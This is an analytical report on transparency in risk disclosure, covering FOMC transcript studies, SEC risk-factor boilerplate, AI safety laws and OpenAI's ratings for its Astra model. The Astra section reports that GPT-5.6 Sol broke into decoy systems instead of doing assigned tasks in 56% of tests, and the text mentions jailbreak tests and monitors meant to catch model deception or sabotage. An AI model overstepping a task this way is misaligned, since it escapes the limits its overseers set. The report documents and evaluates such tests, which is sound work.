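Votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) reveal little of the disagreement among its members. Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that members officially dissented 7.5% of the time but disagreed roughly 30% of the time when they discussed the short-term interest rate. Meade compares this with a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found dissent rates of 9% in official decisions and 40% in the justices' private conference.

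Meade and Stasavage first tested the effect of the change in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using transcripts from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and then the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to say they disagreed with the proposal, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the paper (2004) found the same for the committee's "bias", its leaning on where rates should go next. Voting did not change, as one would expect if publication was the cause, since votes had always been public. But dissenting votes were so rare that a modest change would have been hard to detect.

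*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the effect using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if the rate they recommended was at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change and about 10 percentage points less often after it. Among the regional presidents, the drop was two to four points. The calmer economy of the 1990s, which the statistical controls capture imperfectly, may explain some of the overall drop. The difference between governors and presidents is more reliable because both groups faced the same economy at the same meetings.

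### Why an expert might hide good evidence

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who cares about seeming competent. In the model, the audience always benefits from seeing how things turned out, but it can lose by also seeing what the expert advised, because this can make the advice worse.

Prat's numerical example can be applied to economists who predict recessions. Suppose there are 80 economists, half of them skilled, and none knows which group they belong to. A recession comes half the time. Skilled economists' evidence always points to a recession when one is coming, but is no better than a coin toss when one isn't. Unskilled economists' evidence is no better than a coin toss in either case.

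| | Evidence points to recession | Evidence points to no recession |
|---|---|---|
| Recession comes | 30 economists, 20 skilled | 10 economists, none skilled |
| No recession comes | 20 economists, 10 skilled | 20 economists, 10 skilled |

If all 80 economists report their evidence honestly, 50 are right. Of those 50, 30 are skilled, compared with 10 of the 30 who are wrong. (Prat puts the second share at two in five, but the example's numbers make it one in three.) If the audience sees only who was right, economists who want to look skilled should therefore try to be right, and the best way to do that is to follow their evidence.

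If the audience also sees the predictions, an economist who predicted a recession has a two-in-three chance of being skilled if it comes and an even chance if it doesn't. An economist who predicted no recession has an even chance if none comes and no chance if one does. Predicting a recession is never worse for an economist's reputation and sometimes much better, so economists with evidence against a recession have a reason to hide it. Once everyone predicts a recession, only 40 of the 80 are right, and the audience can no longer tell who is skilled.

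This result depends on skill mainly helping economists recognise years with a recession. If skilled economists also recognised at least three quarters of the years without one, economists would still predict honestly when their advice was published, and the audience would learn more by seeing it. So publishing advice is harmful only when one answer is much better for the expert's reputation than the other.

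Prat also finds that only the fear of being proved wrong deters experts from conforming. If the audience seldom learns the outcome, an expert can safely give the answer that sounds impressive.

### Longer speeches and fewer questions

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) is the best-known study of the text itself. The researchers separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the economy, usually from material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted. The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics. They then measured how widely a member's remarks ranged, how closely they resembled the committee's average, and how likely they were to contain no dissent.

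In the policy discussion after 1993, members spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 45% more numbers. They seem to have been increasingly reading speeches to one another. Part of the drop in statements may be an artefact, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

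Hansen and colleagues then compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders already know a lot about someone who has worked at the Fed for 20 years, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from a published transcript. If concern for reputation is the cause, newcomers should change the most. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change.

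| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech about data | +24% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear difference | +9% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not measured | +3.5% |

Hansen and colleagues see two opposing effects of publication. One is discipline, where people prepare better because outsiders will see how well informed they are. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that differed more from their colleagues'. The other is conformity, where people avoid standing out. In the policy discussion, the same newcomers spoke up less often and covered fewer subjects.

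The evidence that newcomers hid their disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. The 3.5% effect is small, and it is no longer statistically significant when the algorithm uses 70 topics instead of 40. Hansen and colleagues also made the same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of dissent, and found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

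The evidence for discipline also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' extra use of numbers in the discussion of the economy came out at 47.5%, almost the same as the real result of 48% in the table. The false effect wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers attributed it to noise, but it makes the real result less convincing. In the policy discussion the false effect went in the opposite direction, so the 78% looks more reliable. Even there, members might quote more figures to sound prepared, which would be strategic transparency rather than better thinking.

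To see which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to the one that ranks web pages by their links. A member counted as influential if other influential members later talked about the same topics. Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how similarity was measured. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. But a newcomer who could guess what Greenspan would talk about next would also score well on this measure.

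### Better recommendations, perhaps

None of this shows whether interest rates were set better, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim that they were. Iaryczower and colleagues study that question with a model that classifies the economy as in boom or recession and recommendations as tight or loose. They estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although it made them less likely to do so in booms. The gain came mainly from members suppressing a habitual preference for high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. Strategic behaviour can therefore improve a decision if the audience wants impartial advice. The estimate depends on the model, which has to infer what the right policy was.

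The regional presidents also had an audience in their districts. Before the change, their disagreement with the chair had no clear relation to local unemployment. Afterwards, the estimated chance that a typical president would disagree was 29% when local unemployment was about three points below the national rate, and zero when it was about three points above. The interest rate they asked for also fell as local unemployment rose. They may only have become more careful to report what they knew about their districts, but they would have spoken in much the same way if they were thinking of local readers.

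Members can also argue in private before the meeting. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) describes a committee of experts that must publish its transcripts and starts to meet informally beforehand, over lunch or in a colleague's office. The experts settle their differences there and agree with one another on the record. If some members aren't invited, the decision draws on less information than an ordinary closed meeting would have provided. Swank and colleagues consider the Fed's record broadly consistent with this.

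Greenspan did talk informally with the other governors, visiting them in their offices in the week before a meeting. But Hansen and colleagues found that their main results got stronger when they left the governors out, so these visits probably don't explain the changes they measured.

### Recent changes at the Bank of England

The Bank of England tried to keep the discipline that publication encourages while avoiding the conformity. Kevin Warsh, a former member of the Fed's committee, reviewed the Bank's practice in 2014 and met most of the people who had sat on its Monetary Policy Committee since 1997 (*Institutional Design*, 2016). At the time, members debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and kept the first day private. Hansen and colleagues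 approve of this arrangement because members who have made up their minds by the second day have little left to hide, and the prospect of publication pushes them to prepare a coherent argument.

The Bank has since changed what it publishes straight away. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts and publish alternative scenarios. A fan chart shows a widening band of possible inflation rates around the central forecast, but not what would push inflation to the edge of the band. A scenario can show that, for instance by working out what the Bank would expect if wages kept rising quickly, which is much closer to a crux. Since November 2025 the minutes have also included a short statement by each member explaining their vote.

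Nobody seems to have measured yet how the individual statements have affected the debate. The effect may be small, because members' votes were already public and many members explain their views in speeches. The Fed's experience suggests looking at the newest members first, to see whether their statements move closer to the governor's over time.

### What carries over to AI companies

Under the proposal, AI developers would publish a written explanation, whereas the Fed began to publish the debate itself, so the 1993 evidence doesn't give us reason to expect that a company's safety staff would stop arguing if the company published a forecast discussion. They would have reason to hold back if they expected a leak or a lawsuit to expose their own messages as well. The more likely problem is the one Swank and colleagues describe, in which the staff argue in private and then write a tidy account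 for the record.

Concern for reputation readily applies to AI risk ratings too, since safety researchers have careers to protect, and customers, investors and regulators watch the ratings. Which way this pushes a rating depends on what readers think a competent team would say. A team whose customers expect "low" has a reason to write "low", while a team whose peers mostly admire people who spot dangers has a reason to sound alarmed, as the economists in Prat's example do.

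The Fed differs from AI companies in other ways, and most of them make the problem worse for the companies. The Fed has a public mandate, so a member who looks impartial also looks good at the job, whereas a company earns money from the model it is rating. Fed governors are appointed for up to 14 years and regional presidents for five, so Greenspan could not dismiss those who disagreed with him, yet they still objected less often once they had an audience. An employee who disputes a rating just before a product launch has less protection than they did.

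Central bankers also find out within a year or two whether inflation moved as they expected. People who rate catastrophic risk have almost no fear of being proved wrong, and in Prat's model that fear is the only check on conformity.

A company that publishes one collective text may not get much of the discipline effect either. Newcomers at the Fed prepared more because outsiders could see who had said what. If a paragraph on monitoring is unsigned, no one's reputation suffers when it turns out to be wrong. Lawyers may then fill the text with the sort of boilerplate found in company filings.

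### Delay and names as remedies

Delaying publication protects a debate from immediate reactions. Greenspan worried that markets would respond to the committee's thoughts about possible future moves and so limit its options. But a delay of five years didn't stop members from changing how they spoke, so delay offers little protection against worries about reputation. Outsiders can still learn from a delayed record. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) studies the transcripts of 1966 to 1990.

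Five years would be far too long for an AI company, whose customers will have moved on to other models by then. Prat's analysis suggests revealing the advice once people can see how it turned out instead. Suppose a company predicts in January that a search of its old logs will find fewer than five unreported incidents by March. It could publish the prediction at once and the internal arguments about it in April, when readers can judge who was right. For claims that no event will settle, it could release the arguments after a fixed period, perhaps a year, with security details removed.

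The cruxes themselves need to be published promptly, because a warning that half the safety team disagreed with a rating is of little use after the model has been retired.

Collective authorship protects individuals, but it can also distort decisions. In Swank and colleagues' model, a committee that debates in private wants to look united because outsiders take agreement as a sign of competence. Outsiders assume that everyone supported a bold decision, so members may make one on weaker evidence than they should. Naming individuals makes disagreement visible but also makes junior people more cautious.

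Disagreement under one's own name can become normal. Meade reports that Bank of England members dissented in 17% of their official votes in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the rate at the Federal Reserve. But the two committees differ in other ways, and the Fed's chair has traditionally been much more dominant.

At a company, the executive who approves a rating and the head of the safety team could each sign a short statement of their reasons, as the Bank's members now do. Junior staff could submit their own ratings privately before they see the official one, and the company could publish the count without names. A count such as "six of nine assessors chose 'very low' and three chose 'low'" would show the disagreement without exposing any of them.

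## Risk narratives the law requires, from company filings to AI statutes

Since 2005, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to describe their risks in every annual report, in a section headed "Risk Factors". Tens of thousands of these sections are now public, so researchers can study what companies write about risk when the law requires it. The results matter for AI because California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that call for developers to explain the catastrophic risks of their models.

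### What listed companies have to write

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, at first expected only brief risk disclosures. In 1964, it advised companies selling speculative securities to summarise the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It began requiring these summaries for public offerings in 1982 and for annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, who was a commissioner in 2005 and now chairs the SEC, recalls that regulators expected "two or three pages", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026).

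The 2005 rule required companies to disclose "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, point out that a company doesn't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost. It therefore publishes a narrative without a rating. They quote the 2009 report in which Remington Arms, a gun maker, warned investors that weather and "other Acts of God" could destroy the stock in its warehouses.

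Companies also have a legal reason to write these warnings. Suppose a company predicts that sales will grow by 20%, sales fall instead, and shareholders sue. Under a 1995 law, a judge can usually dismiss the suit early, without asking what the managers believed, if the prediction came with a warning that named important factors that could make the results differ ("meaningful cautionary language"). Without such a warning, the shareholders can try to show that the managers knew the prediction was false, and the company may have to hand over internal documents.

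Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, note that the compulsory risk section may count as this kind of warning. If so, companies write it both for investors, who want to know which risks are serious, and for judges, who may check years later whether it listed what went wrong. A long list suits the judges better.

### Whether the text informs investors

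Campbell and colleagues studied 9,076 annual reports for 2005 to 2008. The risk section averaged 4,902 words, about a tenth of the report. The researchers sorted risk-related words into five groups, including financial, tax and legal risk, and compared them with figures investors already had. Companies with more debt gave more of the section to financial risk, and companies whose shares moved closely with the market wrote more about the wider economy. The other three groups showed a similar match.

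They also estimated how much risk language investors would have expected from each company. When a company included more than expected, its share price tended to fall around the filing date and to be more volatile over the following year. After the researchers adjusted for the added risk, these companies also tended to have a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, which is wider when some traders know more than others.

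So the text does carry some information. But counting words mainly identifies a section's topics and is little help in judging the quality of its reasoning. A company with large debts could copy a competitor's paragraph on interest rates and still fit the pattern.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tried to measure something closer to quality. They used software to count specific details, such as names of people, places and organisations, percentages, dates, times and amounts of money, as a share of all the words in the risk-factor section. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence saying that business in an unnamed region relies on one supplier. The sections averaged about five of these details per hundred words.

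Across 14,865 annual reports, share prices moved more in the three days around the filing when the risk section was more specific, but the effect was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to an average move of 4%. To check the result, the researchers gave each company's 2006 score to its reports for 2001 to 2004, before risk sections were required, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose because companies with specific risk sections have more volatile share prices in general.

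Their second test is more useful for AI ratings. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic value for a share beside their main forecast. If the analysts understood the risk, their main forecasts should have had larger errors when the range was wider, just as a hurricane forecaster's errors should be larger when the forecaster expresses more doubt. In 627 cases from the companies with the most and least specific risk sections (the top and bottom fifths), this held only for the most specific group. Those companies may be easier to analyse for other reasons, and all the analysts worked for one bank. Still, the result is some evidence that readers judge uncertainty better when a company gives them details.

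Dates and amounts of money affected share prices the most. An AI developer could write "our monitors missed 3 of 40 planted attacks in May" instead of "our monitoring may not detect all misuse" (both sentences are invented). The score doesn't measure whether a detail is relevant, so a company could raise its score by listing every city where it has an office.

Hope and colleagues also found that companies with more to lose from informing their competitors wrote less specifically. The link between specificity and market reactions was significant only among companies that reported no research spending, whereas AI developers spend heavily on research.

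### How the warnings became boilerplate

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 US companies. The median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used an algorithm to sort the text into 150 topics, three of which accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls and asset valuation. The median company's text on risk factors grew by almost 2,300 words, with a jump in 2005.

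The researchers conclude that the jump mainly reflects the new rules. They found virtually no text on this topic in 16,038 reports from companies outside the United States, either before or after 2005, so a more dangerous world probably doesn't explain the growth.

As the reports grew, they became more repetitive, less specific and more like other companies' reports. The three growing topics contributed a lot to these trends. One typical risk paragraph in the study warns that the loss of key staff "could have a material adverse effect", which almost any company could say. When the new requirements mattered least to a company, it often responded with especially generic text.

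This is the clearest large-scale evidence of performative transparency. The companies complied by publishing thousands of extra words, many of them interchangeable. Dyer and colleagues don't judge whether the text is useful, and a sentence that a company repeats every year can still be true and new to a first-time reader. But a smaller review of 50 large companies, reported in Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, found that their risk factors were typically vague and repetitive, with little that investors could act on.

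The changes from one report to the next may be the most informative part. Economists at Harvard and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes in the wording of annual reports predicted later share prices, although investors hardly reacted at the time, according to BloombergQuint. Investors seem to notice quarterly updates faster, possibly because these are easy to find, while a changed sentence in an annual report sits among tens of thousands of old words. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* reports that companies that updated their risk factors had lower returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. An AI risk report could make changes easy to find by opening with them, as Boston's weather forecasters now do.

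### Why companies keep writing it

Companies write little specific text about their risks, even though investors may value it. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) looks for an explanation in 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough for the 1995 protection. Judges were 7.6% less likely to find the warnings inadequate when the risk section was long (at the upper quartile rather than the lower one), and 13.7% less likely when it was vague rather than specific.

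When Congress passed the law, it stated in its report on the bill that boilerplate should not qualify. But vague warnings cover more of the things that might go wrong, and long ones can look like effort. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by citing risk factors "extending beyond eight pages". Another approved a company's wording because it was nearly identical to wording that a higher court had accepted.

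The study can't prove that vagueness caused the favourable rulings, since the longer and vaguer sections may have been better in ways it didn't measure. But the SEC's letters to companies may put similar pressure on them. The researchers read 200 letters that criticised risk factors. SEC staff most often complained about a lack of specificity, but they asked companies to add a risk in 57 letters and to remove one in only seven. Companies whose wording resembled their competitors' were also slightly less likely to receive a letter.

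A regulator that checks AI risk reports for missing risks would probably get the same result. It could instead ask which three claims matter most to the rating, and send the report back if the answer would fit any other company.

### What the AI rules ask for

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's emergency office summaries, which aren't made public, of the risks from using models inside the company.

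SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and doesn't prescribe a rating scale, so a company can comply without ever calling a risk "low". The company also doesn't have to explain what would change its conclusion. But if it makes an important change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it does not require companies to state cruxes either.

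The European rules come much closer to the proposal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include catastrophic ones. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can sign a Code of Practice to show that it complies. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each such model. In it, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

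That last item requires a company to state its cruxes. The Code also requires the company to update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and at least every six months in most cases for its most capable models. The company must also estimate each risk, but it can choose whether to use words, scores or probabilities.

The public gets much less information. Companies have to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the conditions that would undermine the company's reasoning. An outside researcher may therefore see one of these conditions occur without knowing that it matters, even if officials in Brussels do.

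| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | No set scale; the company defines its own thresholds | Much as in California | An estimate of each risk, in a form the company chooses |
| Reasoning | Public summaries of assessments and results | Much as in California | A detailed justification for accepting the risk |
| Conditions under which the reasoning fails | Not required | Not required | Required in the full report |
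| Who sees the full document | No duty to publish or submit full assessments | Much as in California | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act's duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 |

Publishing a list of conditions could help an attacker if, for example, a company named the exact test its safeguards barely passed. But many conditions carry no such danger. An attacker would learn very little from "We would reconsider if models began to recognise most of our tests", and the Code could require companies to publish conditions of this kind.

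SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

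A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. The companies wrote these frameworks before the California law took effect, so the law can't have caused the vague wording. But the law does little to discourage such wording, and a company that now replaced "may consider" with "will" would take on a new risk of being fined.

### Outside auditors without publication

The White House has focused on internal controls. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

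Neither deadline is for publication. An auditor could conclude that the argument behind a "very low" rating was weak, and the public might never find out. Audits could still improve published reasoning indirectly, because a company that has to explain its argument to an auditor may find gaps in it. A one-page public statement from the auditor, naming the claims it checked and those it couldn't, would add a lot for little effort.

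### Whether candour or vagueness is the bigger legal risk

AI companies have good reason to expect lawyers to read what they write about risk. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. The following month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to stop them from building more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

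A cautious company lawyer could conclude that vague risk statements are safer than specific ones. Suppose a developer writes that its "very low" rating depends on its monitors catching any sustained deception. If a model later deceives users for weeks and someone suffers serious harm, the victim's lawyers can use that statement to show that the company knew its weak point. A sentence such as "no safeguard is perfect" gives them much less to quote. Company leaders may also prefer to stop giving public warnings if those warnings can be used against them in a lawsuit.

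But vague reassurance is also risky. Consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission can subpoena a company's internal messages and compare them with its public rating. A rating of "very low" would look much worse if an internal message had called the evidence thin. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Shareholder suits show the same danger. In the rulings examined in the 2018 study, the most common reason judges found a company's warnings inadequate was that it had left out an important risk. Campbell and colleagues describe a suit against Credit Suisse over its exposure to mortgage-backed securities. The plaintiffs relied heavily on an SEC letter that criticised the bank's disclosures, including its risk section, and the bank settled in 2011 for $70 million.

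Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a similar problem in 2018, when it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had recently discovered a flaw that exposed the private data of Google+ users. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over the statement, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

These cases mostly punish companies for hiding facts, so they give an AI developer a strong reason to disclose an incident. They give it a much weaker reason to publish a crux, because no shareholder has an obvious claim against a company for failing to say which future test result would change its assessment. A lawyer who advises a company not to publish its reasoning about the future is probably right about the company's narrow interest.

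Even if a company keeps its safety team's main doubts out of its public statements, a court can order it to produce any internal record of them. The company can rule this out only by never writing the doubts down, but then the people who decide whether to release a model may not see them.

### A safe harbour for candid reasoning

Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for candour with a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The SEC is considering a new one for ordinary companies. In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked for comments by April on how the SEC could stop compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. In February he suggested protecting companies that leave out generic risks. According to Global Relay, leaving out risks that are likely to affect most businesses would not count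 as a material omission.

This would remove one reason for padding, but it wouldn't reward a company for being specific about the risks that remain. Investors are wary of going further. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* quotes the New York City Comptroller's Office telling the SEC that "liability drives reliability". In November the SEC (2026) proposed new disclosure rules for executive pay, but the proposal did not cover risk factors.

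AI developers already have a small safe harbour in California. SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But this protects a company only from penalties under that ban, so a victim's lawyers can still quote the same text in a negligence case. The 1995 law is also narrow, since it covers only private suits under securities law.

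A broader version could protect a published crux from being used as proof of negligence, without protecting what the company did afterwards. Say a developer writes in January that it expects its monitors to catch nine in ten attempts at sabotage, and learns in June that they catch half. The protection would cover the January statement if the company believed it at the time, but not repeating it in July or leaving the monitors as they were. Similarly, US federal courts don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because people might otherwise hesitate to make it.

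It is hard to establish whether a company "believed it at the time". The 1995 law lets judges avoid that question by looking only at the text, which may be why long, vague text came to help companies. A test of sincerity would fix this, but it would bring back the searches through internal documents that the law was meant to prevent. Regulators could shorten these searches by requiring companies to file their cruxes before release, as the EU's Code in effect already does. A court could then compare the public text with the dated filing.

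## OpenAI and Google DeepMind risk ratings and the reasons given for them

OpenAI's ratings are a useful test of the proposal because the company publicly revised one. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability in its next model. Less than four weeks later it concluded that the model had reached that level, and published much of the evidence.

### How OpenAI arrives at a rating

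OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly adds to an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, such as by helping an expert develop a pathogen as bad as the worst known ones. OpenAI dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions.

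These ratings describe what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's "very low" describes the risk left once safeguards are in place, so comparing it with OpenAI's "High" makes little sense. OpenAI judges the remaining risk separately, by asking whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, and publishes a yes or no answer.

To rate a model, OpenAI staff first run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score indicating that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory trial. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can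 act without consulting them. The members are therefore much less independent than the central bankers who still became quieter once they had an audience.

OpenAI bases its risk ratings on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so a score above the threshold doesn't determine the rating by itself. This is reasonable because tests can be faulty, but it means outsiders can't work out the rating from the scores. They need the reasoning too, and OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions.

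In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document to explain how it meets its new legal duties, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. By August, the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

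A model has Critical cyber ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over its hacking ability.

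The announcement has some of the virtues of a forecast discussion. OpenAI published it within a day and explained what had changed and how it was responding. But the announcement gave no test scores and didn't describe a result that would settle the question either way.

OpenAI published the evidence in September, in *Path to Astra* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Several of the tests use V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

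| Test | Result | Weakness as evidence for "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | Astra may have learned about old flaws in training; in one task it attacked through a different flaw that it remembered |
| Exploiting 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ends | 31.5%, against 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol | All the flaws are in one piece of software |
| Attacking a browser and an operating system with no expert guidance | Broke into the official browser release after 41 hours of work and took control of the operating system within 12 | Only two targets |
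| 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company | Solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful attack on a fully hardened target, and none of the seven hardest challenges solved |

The browser and operating-system attacks are the strongest evidence, because Astra found the flaws itself and the experts were only allowed to supervise. But the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and these attacks cover only two. Irregular's result points the other way, though it did see Astra break into real browsers, phones and cloud databases, so it may use "fully hardened" for a tougher class of target. Astra may also have done better in OpenAI's tests because it could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Or OpenAI may have decided that two successes were enough to justify caution. The system card contains both findings but no explanation of how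 OpenAI weighed them.

It also doesn't name a result that would have kept Astra at High. OpenAI could have done this in two sentences without revealing anything to attackers. An invented example is: "We treat two unaided attacks on hardened products as sufficient. If neither had worked on an official release, we would have stayed at 'cannot rule out'."

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a page of seven key points, leaves the reasoning to a much longer document, so busy readers get less of it. The first point covers the Critical rating. It paraphrases the definition and then lists safeguards, but gives no test results.

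OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI placed decoy systems beside extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether models would break into the decoys instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Astra's results are large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol's, but readers can't tell what score would have been too low. In 2025 OpenAI had committed to halting the development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. By September it had said that the safeguards must cover criminals using the model and the model acting on its own, but not what level of protection would be adequate.

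### The same word for different evidence

The evidence for Astra's High biological rating is weaker. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra refuses to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
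| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI decided to treat it "precautionarily" as High. It passed the tacit-knowledge test only because refusals were counted as correct. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.3%), and counting another 16 refusals raised its score to 90%. OpenAI also thinks that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may have become too easy to tell models apart, and it may retire both, which would leave one pass and one fail.

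OpenAI also treats the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High, although each passed only two of the four tests on its reported scores. A High rating therefore doesn't require three passes, and the published thresholds don't determine it. OpenAI's decision may still be right, since unnecessary safeguards would do little harm compared with an epidemic.

This part of the card contains something close to a crux. OpenAI writes that further wet-lab studies, in which people try real laboratory work with a model's help, "may ultimately change this conclusion". This would be a proper crux if OpenAI also said when the studies will finish and how small a benefit to novices would lower the rating.

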